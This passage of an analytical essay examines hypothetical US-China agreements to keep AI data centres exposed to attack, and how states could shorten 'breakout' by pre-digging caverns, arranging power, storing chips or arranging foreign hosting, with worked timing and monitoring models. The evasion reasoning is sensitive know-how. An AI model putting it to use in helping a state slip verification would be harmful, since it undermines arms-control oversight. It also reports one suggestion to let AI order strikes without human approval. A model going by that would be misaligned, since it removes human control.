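# Preparations that shorten the time needed to harden AI compute, and whether an agreement could limit them

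## Agreed vulnerability of AI sites and what breakout means

Under a vulnerability agreement, rival states would keep their large AI data centres open to attack by each other. No such agreement exists. The idea comes from a small body of writing, most of it since 2025, about how the United States and China might stop each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field that matters to state power. If each state can stop the other by attacking its data centres, each has less reason to race. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which kept both superpowers open to each other's missiles.

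Exposure can be temporary. A government could keep all its AI buildings above ground and in plain view, as promised, while it dug tunnels, bought spare generators, stored chips and arranged for hosting abroad. If it later withdrew from the agreement, it would need far less time to put its AI out of reach than its rival had assumed. Very little writing deals directly with whether an agreement could limit such preparations, so much of the answer has to come from related subjects, starting with the machines.

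### Why AI sites are easy to find and hit

A vulnerability agreement would expose AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the buildings, power and cooling they need. A large AI data centre is a group of warehouse-like halls full of racks of these chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them working as one machine and constantly exchanging results, so companies pack them close together. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, so every hall needs pumps and pipes inside and chillers or cooling towers outside. Power arrives through a substation with large transformers, or from gas turbines on the site, with batteries and diesel generators in reserve.

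Much of this equipment stands in the open, where satellites can photograph it, and an analyst can roughly estimate how many chips are running by counting the cooling units and turbines. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the biggest sites as the size of small cities, using whole power plants' worth of electricity. A smaller hall that draws a few tens of megawatts looks much like any other data centre, so outsiders may not know where all of these halls are.

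An attacker can stop AI chips without reaching them by cutting off their power or cooling. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI development, warned that frontier research was open to espionage and sabotage, particularly by China. Perrigo saw a redacted copy for TIME and, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, highlighted its finding that relatively cheap sabotage threatened the leading data centres. That finding was a judgement about weaknesses, but physical attacks on data centres in 2026 have made it less hypothetical.

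### The MAIM thesis

The best-known argument for leaving AI sites exposed is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would try to stop it from gaining that control. In their view the rivals could do so, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than building one. Hackers could corrupt a training run, and as a last resort missiles could destroy the data centre. A government that understands this expects its own bid for dominance to fail, and holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the result with nuclear deterrence and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

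The threat of attack is a weaker deterrent if the sites can survive one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore claim that formal understandings not to fortify data centres would help to keep the standoff stable. This is the basic idea of a vulnerability agreement. Because fortifying takes years, however, it is hard to say when a party has broken such an agreement. Moving a rack of chips underground clearly counts as fortifying, but digging an empty tunnel may not.

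Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines how likely the standoff is by restating the argument as three claims and assigning a probability to each. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and notes that the roles could be reversed.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence: about 70%.
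- Given that, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: about 60%.
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying these gives roughly 25% for what Delaney calls descriptive MAIM, the thesis that such threats and attacks will in fact hold AI development back. He distinguishes this from normative MAIM, the thesis that it would be good if they did. The inputs are one informed person's judgement, and small changes in them change the product a lot. Adding ten points to each raises it to 39%.

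Some of the doubt concerns what a rival can see. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, but following a technology is easier than foreseeing its effects, and a sudden jump in capability could catch Beijing unprepared. There is also no obvious threshold that would justify an attack, because a state can add compute month by month without any single event, like a missile launch, that gives its rival a clear occasion to act. Delaney replies that an unclear threshold can still deter, and gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly which aerial incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot but is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot.

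Delaney's remaining doubt is that the United States might carry on under attack, in hardened underground data centres or by spreading training over many sites. He replies that compute is very centralised at present and that defending it would take so much time, effort and money that China might catch up meanwhile. That reply assumes the work has yet to start. A state that has already dug the caverns and bought the generators has spent much of that time, effort and money, so the reply is less reassuring. Delaney lists hardening data centres in advance among the sensible policies for anyone who would rather see the United States race than submit to MAIM. For those with the opposite preference, he suggests remote sites, where an attack would kill fewer people, and deliberately stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

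### Plan A and its exposed sites

MAIM's proponents think it arises more or less by itself. The fullest proposal for building such a standoff on purpose is Plan A, which appeared in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal on the brink of a runaway race that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

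Under the deal, both governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing chips through sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, the project thinks they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips then go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side may audit.

The deal creates a danger because compute keeps growing under it while governments hold back the software. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, describes this danger. The world's stock of AI compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and by about the same factor again by 2040. On the project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes a software-driven race to superintelligence about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a race that would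 once have lasted a year would take about two weeks, and by 2040 it might take a day. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built after the deal if it breaks down, which would return everyone to roughly where they started.

The project's name for this is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would depend on the United States in the same way. A government that caught the other cheating could withhold the messages and bomb the other's data centres. Chip factories and robots would be in special zones that are easy to attack, because a country whose factories and robots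 survived could soon rebuild its data centres.

Countries would also keep some chips in "cold storage", outside the threat of destruction, to restore the balance of compute that existed before the deal. Each country's share would match what it owned then: 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. If the two countries destroyed each other's exposed compute in 2040, China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to about a tenth. The stored chips would presumably also help a government that wanted protected compute running soon after the exposed sites were gone, so the agreement would need rules about where the chips are stored and how quickly they could return to service.

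Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that vulnerability need not produce stability and can invite pre-emption, seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence rests on forces that survive a first strike. In his account, data centres in Mongolia would be valuable hostages, subject to the "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure that makes crises worse. He adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when they are sovereign states with their own interests.

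The objection has weight, but how much depends on what compute the attacker would have left afterwards. A state that strikes first can expect to lose its own exposed sites in return. Striking first therefore gains it little unless it also has protected compute ready to run, in which case it may end up with an advantage. This goes further than Friedman's argument, but it suggests that hidden or half-finished protection would both help a state escape an agreement and make the pre-emption he fears more attractive. A rival that merely suspected such protection would also have a reason to strike early.

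*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a different imbalance, in which a state whose economy relied less on AI chips might destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage, even without an AI emergency. It also argues that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, and no equivalent of the radar stations that give a government unmistakable warning of incoming missiles. A member of the project replied that the loose structure was better than the status quo and invited suggestions for a better one.

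Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents a first strike, but Plan A relies on a strike for enforcement, so the same fear may prevent enforcement. A government that discovered cheating would have to choose between a race in which both sides kept their data centres and a certain, enormous economic loss. It would have only days to act and might spend them deliberating. Of the criticisms, this seems the most damaging to any vulnerability agreement, because better sensors and faster missiles would not solve the problem. Forethought tentatively suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval, which gives some idea of how hard the problem is.

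Plan A does not claim to be likely. Rodriguez and Cox give their odds of Plan A, or something like it, as 5–20%. Friedman reports odds of 3–15% from individual authors, and the project's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

US and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Within days, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express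 Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The agenda of the US-China dialogue is modest. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, reported a November speech by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. He said the two sides were setting up a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents, and expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He also said that neither side should have illusions about their differences, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported. Later that month Trump and Xi met in China and, Bessent said, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. On the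 same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

None of the subjects made public by late November 2026 concerns the location or protection of data centres. The two governments could be going further in confidential talks, but there is no public sign that they are negotiating a vulnerability agreement. They have something closer to the modest measures that Friedman prefers to Plan A, such as notifications and crisis hotlines. A working incident channel would still be of some use to a later agreement, because a government could ask about a suspicious building site before deciding that the other side was acting in bad faith.

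### Exposed posture, breakout and preparation

Arms controllers have long used "breakout" mainly for a state's dash from permitted nuclear activity to a bomb. Delaney uses the word for a secret dash to superintelligence. For a vulnerability agreement, it is more useful to define breakout more narrowly and physically, as a state putting enough compute beyond its rival's reach to matter. The examples below use one imaginary state and invented time periods.

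| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed posture | The state of compliance: AI compute above ground, in known places and concentrated enough to be struck | The state runs its chips in three declared complexes, all within range of its rival's missiles |
| Hardening | Protecting compute against physical attack, chiefly by putting it underground | It moves racks and cooling plant into a rock cavern |
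| Dispersal | Spreading compute over many sites so that no single attack disables it | It divides one complex among sixty small halls |
| Breakout | Leaving the exposed posture by hardening, dispersing or hiding enough compute to matter | It moves enough chips into the cavern to go on training a leading model under attack |
| Breakout time | The time from the decision to break out until the protected compute is running | It starts from bare rock and needs 36 months |
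| Response time | The time a rival needs to detect a breakout, decide and act | The rival takes two months to notice, two to decide and one to strike: five in all |
| Latent preparation | A step that breaks no limit by itself but shortens a later breakout | The state dug the cavern years ago, as an archive |

An agreement can hold a state in the exposed posture only while breakout time is longer than response time. In the example, the rival has 31 months to spare. But if the cavern already exists and the state needs only four months to fit it out and move the chips, the protected compute will be running a month before the rival can strike, even though the state complied fully until it decided to leave. A latent preparation is a hedge only if the state makes it to keep this option open, but a cavern that really was meant as an archive saves just as much time.

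Forethought is concerned about a software race inside an exposed data centre, which might be over in days and leave hardly any time to respond. Moving compute underground would take months or years if the state starts from nothing, because it requires construction, deliveries and power connections.

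## How preparation shortens breakout time

How long a breakout takes depends on what the state already has when it starts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "compute breakout time" when discussing how long an actor would need to carry out a prohibited AI activity, such as making chips in secret or building a covert data centre. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI work. One of the roughly 400 research questions in their paper is how long a state would take to build covert data centres from various starting points, which they think matters a lot for a standoff like the one MAIM describes.

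Barnett and Scher suggest that states could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers destroyed existing warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Preparation shortens breakout times, and ordinary project planning gives a rough idea of how much time it saves.

### The slowest step sets the pace

An underground data centre needs space, power and chips. A state can pursue all three at once, since the people digging a cavern do not have to wait for the people ordering transformers. Fitting out comes last: workers install the racks, connect the power and cooling, and test the machines. If they can start only when the space, power and chips are all ready, then:

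**Breakout time = the longest of (space, power, chips) + fitting out**

Suppose that digging a cavern takes 36 months, securing power 30, buying chips 12 and fitting out 9. Real figures vary a great deal with the rock, the grid and the chip market. A state that starts from nothing needs 36 + 9 = 45 months, because it can secure power and buy chips while it digs.

The state already owns chips, but they are running in its exposed sites, where the rival can watch them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests security cameras in AI data centres to help ensure that nobody diverts the chips. If the state emptied the halls, the cameras would reveal it at once, so the example assumes that the state buys a second set and leaves the first one running. Nuclear history offers some support for this assumption. According to *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and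 colleagues, 2009), a study of how to delay such a programme, most states that sought nuclear weapons set up separate military programmes rather than divert material from civilian plants under inspection.

The table shows what the state gains by having each combination ready before it decides to break out.

| Ready in advance | Slowest remaining step | Breakout time (months) | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
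| Nothing | Space, 36 | 45 | 0 |
| Chips | Space, 36 | 45 | 0 |
| Power | Space, 36 | 45 | 0 |
| Power and chips | Space, 36 | 45 | 0 |
| Space | Power, 30 | 39 | 6 |
| Space and chips | Power, 30 | 39 | 6 |
| Space and power | Chips, 12 | 21 | 24 |
| Space, power and chips | None | 9 | 36 |

If the state digs the cavern first, breakout time falls from 45 months to 39. Arranging the power then cuts it to 21, and storing the chips cuts it to 9. In the reverse order, storing the chips and arranging the power save no time, and digging the cavern then saves all 36 months.

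The same cavern can thus shorten breakout time by 6 months or 36, depending on what else the state has. This makes preparations hard to judge one at a time. An inspector could correctly report that a warehouse of chips does not shorten breakout time, and a year later say the same of a new set of generators. If the state then dug a tunnel, it might look like another archive or road project, but it would cut the breakout time by four fifths.

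In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks, and a task's slack is how long it can be delayed without delaying the whole project. In the example, the chips have 24 months of slack, so a state starting from nothing could dig for two years before ordering chips. A rival that watched only the chip market would then learn of the breakout with 21 months left instead of 45.

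Spending more money can also shorten a step, though Brown and colleagues assume that each task has a minimum time regardless of spending. Faster digging alone can cut breakout time by at most six months, because after that the digging takes no longer than the power supply. The same limit applies to half-finished preparations. If a tunnel is already half dug, 18 months of digging remain, but breakout time falls only to 39 months because the power supply still takes 30.

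Fitting out comes after everything else, so each month saved there shortens the breakout by a month, whatever else the state has prepared. With space and power ready, breakout time is 21 months. It falls to 17 if the state has also laid the cooling pipes and cable trays, which cuts fitting out from nine months to five. Those four months can determine whether the rival is able to stop the breakout, even though the pipes may seem minor compared with the tunnel itself.

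The formula can also overstate the time a state needs. *Compute at Scale* (2023), an investigation of the data centre industry, reports that companies commonly open part of a site while still building the rest, to earn a return sooner. A state that is breaking out could do the same. If a third of the cavern could hold enough compute to change the balance between the two states, and digging proceeded at a steady pace, the space would take 12 months to dig instead of 36. The wait for a large transformer might not shrink in the same proportion. An estimate of breakout time should therefore start from the smallest installation that would change the balance, which may be much smaller than the sites the states use now.

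### How much time the rival has

Suppose the rival needs 12 months to detect and confirm the breakout and another six to decide and act, for a total of 18. If the state has only dug its cavern, breakout takes 39 months, which leaves the rival plenty of time. If it has also arranged the power, breakout takes 21 months, three more than the rival needs. If it has also stored the chips, breakout takes nine months, and the protected compute would start running while the rival was still gathering evidence.

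The chip purchase saves 12 months and the power preparation saves 18, but only the chip purchase crosses the threshold. The time a preparation saves is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

By the same formula, fitting out takes nine of the 18 months, so a breakout succeeds if space, power and chips would each take less than nine more months. The state need not finish any of them beforehand. A cavern a little over three quarters dug, a power project with eight months to run and a place near the front of a chip supplier's queue would be enough. The agreement is safe as long as any one of the three is sure to take more than nine months. Space and power take much longer than that if the state has made no preparations. Chips take 12 months, only three more than the threshold, so a slightly better market or a slightly slower rival would remove the margin.

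Preparation may also lengthen a rival's response time. A state starting from bare rock has to haul away spoil, string power lines and take delivery of heavy equipment, all of which satellites can photograph. A state that did those things years ago, for stated civilian reasons, only has to carry racks into an existing cavern. Its rival may take longer to notice this, while having less time to respond. However, a rival that has watched the lawful preparations accumulate can prepare too. It can shorten the six months for deciding and acting by settling in advance what would trigger an attack and keeping the means of attack ready. That would restore some of the margin, but a government prepared to attack so quickly is more likely to act on a false alarm.

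A treaty can give the rival more time by requiring notice of withdrawal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. After leaving, it would still face "Protective Actions" if credible evidence showed that it was working towards superintelligence.

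In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a much shorter withdrawal notice of four months for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips to match the members and started building, members would need to withdraw in time to stay ahead of it. Finke bases the recommendation on construction times for ordinary data centres. The fastest gigawatt site now planned would take 12 months, and the fastest leading facility completed so far took about four. Finke warns that construction could become faster, especially for the smallest sites that a treaty would restrict.

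A long notice period for withdrawal protects the states that stay, but makes it harder for a member to leave in a hurry. Protecting the remaining states seems more important for a vulnerability agreement. In the worked example, the rival needs 12 months to detect a breakout and six more to decide and act. Notice would remove the 12 months of detection, so the rival could act before even a fully prepared state, which needs nine months to get its protected compute running. But a state that means to break out in secret will not give notice, and the rival would still need all 18 months.

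### Routes around a limit

An agreement may not have to limit every preparation, because breakout can be no faster than its slowest step. If an agreement prevented states from digging suitable caverns in advance, breakout would take 45 months however many chips and generators a state had stored. Such a limit works best on a long-lead item, one that takes so long to obtain that it determines how long the whole project takes.

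However, Brown and colleagues show that the slowest step is not always the best place to impose a delay. In one of their examples, five tasks on the critical path take four weeks each, and interference can delay any of them by two weeks. Another task, off the critical path, takes 12 weeks and has two weeks of slack, but interference can delay it by six. Delaying it sets the project back four weeks, twice as much as delaying any one critical task.

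Limits on chip purchases could have a similar effect. Suppose an agreement required the rival's approval for large purchases, and this stretched the wait for chips from 12 months to 42. The rule would lengthen breakout by only six months, from 45 to 51, for a state that has prepared nothing, but by 30 months, from 21 to 51, for a state with its cavern and power ready. The prepared state is the one that worries its rival, so the rule would add the most delay where the rival needs it.

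States plan around the agreements they sign. Brown and colleagues model this kind of adaptation for a state trying to make its first few uranium bombs as quickly as possible. An opponent with a limited budget chooses which tasks to delay. The state sees the choice and picks the fastest plan still open, either by putting more resources into certain tasks or by switching between three methods of enriching uranium. Harney, Brown and colleagues write in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* that switching to a quicker technology uses up more of the state's limited resources. A determined state may well accept that, so the value of a limit depends on the best plan the state has left after adapting to it.

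For AI compute, one such plan is to use someone else's data centre. Suppose a friendly country already has a large one with its own power and chips, and has agreed to make it available on request. Suppose also that the rival would hesitate to bomb a country that is not party to the quarrel. The state might be able to move its models and data there in four months. It would then have two routes out of the exposed posture, a cavern at home in 45 months and foreign hosting in four. Its breakout time is the shorter of the two:

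**Breakout time = the shortest of the routes, where each route takes as long as its slowest step plus fitting out**

A perfect ban on tunnels would still leave this state four months from breakout, because the host country offers space, power and chips together and the state would not have to wait for each of them. A ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines, which Barnett and Scher mention as a possible early agreement, would also leave it four months away. Breakout time depends on the shortest complete route, not the shortest step. Chips take only 12 months in the example, but a state that had them by then would still have nowhere safe to run them.

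The rival's response time may also differ between routes. If hosting takes four months but the rival can persuade the host to refuse within three, hosting is less dangerous than a prepared cavern that takes nine months when the rival needs 18 to respond. Each route therefore needs its own comparison of the two times, and the agreement is only as safe as the route on which the rival has the least time to spare.

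In the nuclear study, all three enrichment methods required cascade loading, the feeding of uranium into the linked stages that enrich it. This task remained a weak point for the builder however much or little effort the opponent could spend. An AI agreement would benefit from a similar bottleneck, and chips are the obvious candidate, since a state needs them whether it runs them at home or abroad. Counting only the state's own chips would not be enough, because a foreign host may have plenty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions a further-reaching option, a lock in every new AI chip that needs continuing approval from several parties, much like Plan A's "continue" messages. The lock would stay with the chip in a cavern or a foreign data centre. It would not affect older chips, and Forethought points out that a state planning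 to cheat could secretly disable shutdown mechanisms beforehand.

### How a shorter window raises the cost of monitoring

The time a rival takes to detect a breakout, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends in practice on luck and on how much the parties spend on inspectors, satellites and spies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), of Texas A&M University, uses an economic model to relate this spending to the time available. In the model, two countries have agreed to stop advancing their AI, but either could secretly continue. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the two race on even terms.

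The model gives each outcome a value:

- 2.5 for each country if both keep the agreement
- 3.2 for a country that cheats without an answer from the other
- 1.0 for each country if both race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other cheats

Monitoring turns up evidence of cheating at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. A finding is useful only if it comes within the response window, *w* months, while there is still time to act on it. The chance that no finding comes in time is e^(−*mw*), so that is a cheat's chance of success. Cheating does not pay if its average value is no higher than the value of compliance:

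3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

Rearranging gives e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2, and taking logarithms gives the result:

***m* ≥ 0.383 / *w***

With a 12-month window, the countries need 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months on average. Halving the window to six months doubles the required rate to 0.064 a month.

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, and monitoring at rate *m* reduces that gain by 27*m*, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. A six-month window requires a higher rate than this. The required rate equals the highest rate the countries will accept when the window is 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, cooperation fails even though adequate monitoring may be technically possible.

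With a 12-month window and just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. It is deterred only because cheating is, on average, no better for it than complying. A government that wanted to keep a rival's chance of success to 10% would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the 0.056 that the parties would pay for. For 0.056 findings a month to be enough, the window would have to be about 41 months.

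Gan's main finding is that the time to respond shrinks while both countries comply. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months after a year of compliance, and in 5.7 months after two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months, although the visible gap in capability has not changed. Gan concludes that the visible gap is a poor measure of the time to respond. The number of exposed data centres would also be a poor measure if it stayed the same while their owner accumulated tunnels and generators.

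Gan models secret advances in AI capability, so applying the model to hardening extends the paper. In this extension, the window is breakout time minus the six months the rival needs to decide and act. With the figures from the worked example and Gan's original values, the monitoring needed would be as follows.

| State's position | Breakout time (months) | Window (months) | Findings needed per month | Below the 0.056 ceiling? |
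|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ready | 45 | 39 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Space ready | 39 | 33 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Space and power ready | 21 | 15 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Space, power and chips ready | 9 | 3 | 0.128 | No |
| Foreign hosting agreed | 4 | None | No rate is enough | No |

The chip purchase again breaks the agreement, this time by making monitoring five times as expensive. With foreign hosting, the rival could learn of the breakout on the first day and still be too late.

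Preparation could also make cheating more attractive by covering part of its cost in advance. Gan sets the cost of active AI development at 0.8. If earlier preparations had reduced the remaining cost to 0.5, successful cheating would be worth 3.5 instead of 3.2 and a race 1.3 instead of 1.0, while compliance would still be worth 2.5. The state would then have more to gain by cheating and less to lose if the agreement failed, so the shortest workable window would rise from 6.9 months to 13.6. The state with space and power ready, whose window is 15 months, would exceed that minimum by only 1.4 months, even before it bought any extra chips.

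These figures are not estimates of how real governments would behave. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The results are also sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement in the main example from 18.9 months to 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The inverse relation between monitoring and time is more robust. For any fixed set of payoffs, halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

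Two assumptions in Gan's model fit hardening badly. The model assumes that every finding is true and public, but if inspectors find a cavern, its purpose may be in dispute for months, leaving less time to respond. The model also assumes that a country responds to cheating by restarting its own research, which is worth 1.0 to it, compared with 0.6 for doing nothing. Under a vulnerability agreement, the response is an attack. Forethought doubts that governments would go through with one, and monitoring will not deter a state that expects no attack.

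## Tunnels and caverns dug in advance

In the worked example, digging the cavern takes 36 months, longer than any other step. Records of large excavations suggest this is about right for a state that starts with no tunnels and works at an ordinary civilian pace. A state in a hurry might finish in two years, and one with a suitable old mine could skip most of the digging.

### What AI chips need underground

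An underground site needs halls wide and high enough for rows of racks, and the racks have to stand close together because the cables connecting them are short. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a reach of about 3 metres for copper cables between racks and about 50 metres for the optical cables to the first layer of switches. Small chambers scattered through an old mine would therefore be unsuitable, but parallel halls joined by short passages would work.

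People also have to be able to work inside the site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many repairs are manual, such as unplugging a connector or cleaning dust off a fibre. This is one reason Teague and colleagues think a state evading an agreement is less likely to put its chips on the seabed than underground.

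The depth the halls need depends on the weapon they must withstand. Survival Condo, a Kansas firm that sells bunkers, builds them 60 metres down with concrete walls almost three metres thick. A physicist told Semafor that a missile landing within about 300 metres would still damage such a bunker. A mountain gives more cover, and crews can drive a tunnel in from the side instead of sinking a shaft. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former olivine mine in western Norway, lies 700 metres inside a mountain, according to DCD's *Data mining* (2025).

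Deep rock does not protect a site's entrances, and one bomb could close a site that has a single tunnel. A site therefore needs several entrances, far apart, and separate routes for its power cables. Datacenter Forum reported that Lefdal's owners put its transformers in separate halls deep in the mountain, partly to defend against drones.

Removing heat is probably the hardest problem. Rock conducts heat slowly, so nearly all of it has to leave in water or air. A site that draws 130 MW would need about three tonnes of cooling water a second if the water warmed by 10°C. Lefdal uses cold water from a fjord and has heat exchangers that handle 7.5 MW each. A 130 MW site would need 18 of them. A site without a fjord, lake or large river would probably need cooling towers on the surface, where an attacker could reach them.

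### How much rock to remove

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the space that 100,000 H100s would need.

1. *Compute at Scale* gives 10.2 kW as the power capacity of a server with eight H100s. The site needs 12,500 of these servers, which together draw about 130 MW. Teague and colleagues arrive at 150 MW.
2. Lefdal's air-cooled halls can supply 10 MW each, with up to 50 kW per rack. Four H100 servers in one rack would draw 41 kW, so 13 such halls would be enough.
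3. Each hall is 12 metres high and has up to 800 square metres of usable space per floor. That makes 9,600 cubic metres per hall, or about 125,000 for all 13.
4. Transformers, pumps, corridors and access tunnels also take up room. At Hyper-Kamiokande, a neutrino detector under construction in Japan, the tunnels and side chambers added about half as much again to the volume of the main cavern. A data centre has more plant to house, so this estimate doubles the figure to 250,000 cubic metres.

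The doubling is a guess, and the total could easily be off by half in either direction.

Newer chips need much less space for the same computing power. A data centre at Narvik in northern Norway should have the equivalent of 265,000 H100s running on 92 MW by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026). With chips like those, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need only 35 MW and, if space shrinks in proportion to power, about 67,000 cubic metres. The full 250,000 cubic metres could then hold the equivalent of about 375,000 H100s. An empty cavern can therefore hold more computing power with each generation of chips.

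A gigawatt site would need nearly two million cubic metres on the same assumptions, compared with about 1.3 million for the underground powerhouse of China's Baihetan dam.

### How long the digging takes

*Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern* (Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) reports that crews at Hyper-Kamiokande began the access tunnels in May 2021, started on the main cavern in November 2022 and finished in July 2025. They removed 479,000 cubic metres of rock in 51 months, or about 9,400 a month. At that rate, removing 250,000 cubic metres would take 27 months. The project officially started 15 months before digging began, and its engineers used that time to drill boreholes and test the rock. Including that preparation brings the total to 42 months.

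Crews in South Dakota were somewhat faster in digging the caverns for another neutrino detector, the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment. They blasted and removed close to 800,000 tons of rock in about two years, according to Fermilab, which hosts the experiment. At typical rock densities, that is 260,000 to 290,000 cubic metres, slightly more than the data centre would need. However, Physics World dates the start of construction to 2017, four years before the excavation began.

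Neither project was designed for speed. In hard rock, a crew drills holes, sets off explosives, clears the rubble and reinforces the new surface before drilling again. Asaoka and colleagues report an advance of 3–4 metres per cycle. If crews dug halls 15 metres wide in two layers, each 6 metres high, each blast would free about 300 cubic metres. The whole site would take roughly 800 blasts, or 26 months at one blast a day. Three crews working at separate rock faces could finish in nine months. Equipment is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Tunnels and Tunnelling reports that modern machines can tunnel faster than machines could in 2000.

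The three crews cannot spread out until the access tunnels have been dug. At Hyper-Kamiokande, 18 months passed between the first blasting for the access tunnels and the start of the main cavern. A state that had dug only the access tunnels might therefore save a year or more later, although the tunnels themselves would provide very little usable space.

A hurried project might take about two years, with 12 to 18 months for access and nine for the halls. An ordinary one might take 27 to 42 months, so the 36 months in the worked example is a reasonable estimate, but digging could take less time. If it took only 24 months, supplying power would be the slowest step, and digging in advance would save time only if the state had also arranged the power in advance.

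Digging can take longer than these figures if the rock is bad. Hyper-Kamiokande's main cavern was finished about six months late because its walls needed more reinforcement than expected, according to the University of Tokyo. A state can absorb such a delay if it digs years ahead, but not if it has already begun its breakout.

### Why two published estimates differ

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as a standard one, which they say adds several years. They cite no source and do not say how long a standard data centre takes. Larry Hall, the owner of Survival Condo, estimated in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that building underground takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. The ratio between his estimates is much smaller, from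 slightly over one to a little over two.

Much of the gap may come from different assumptions about how long an ordinary data centre takes to build. *Compute at Scale* reported in 2023 that well-run large projects usually took under a year. Three to five times one year is three to five years, which is compatible with Hall's "more than three years" and with the 45 months of the worked example. The same multiple of Hall's own baseline would be 4.5 to 15 years.

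They also have different buildings in mind. Hendrycks and his co-authors are thinking of the world's largest supercomputer, while most of Hall's clients want something smaller than a city block. Both have a stake in the answer, since the MAIM argument is stronger if protection is slow, and Hall sells bunkers. The bunker builders who spoke to Semafor could not point to a completed project.

The estimate in years is more useful than the multiple of three to five. Companies have become much faster at building on the surface, but that doesn't make blasting rock any faster. Finke's fastest completed site took about four months, so the multiple would give only 12 to 20 months for building underground.

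### What it costs

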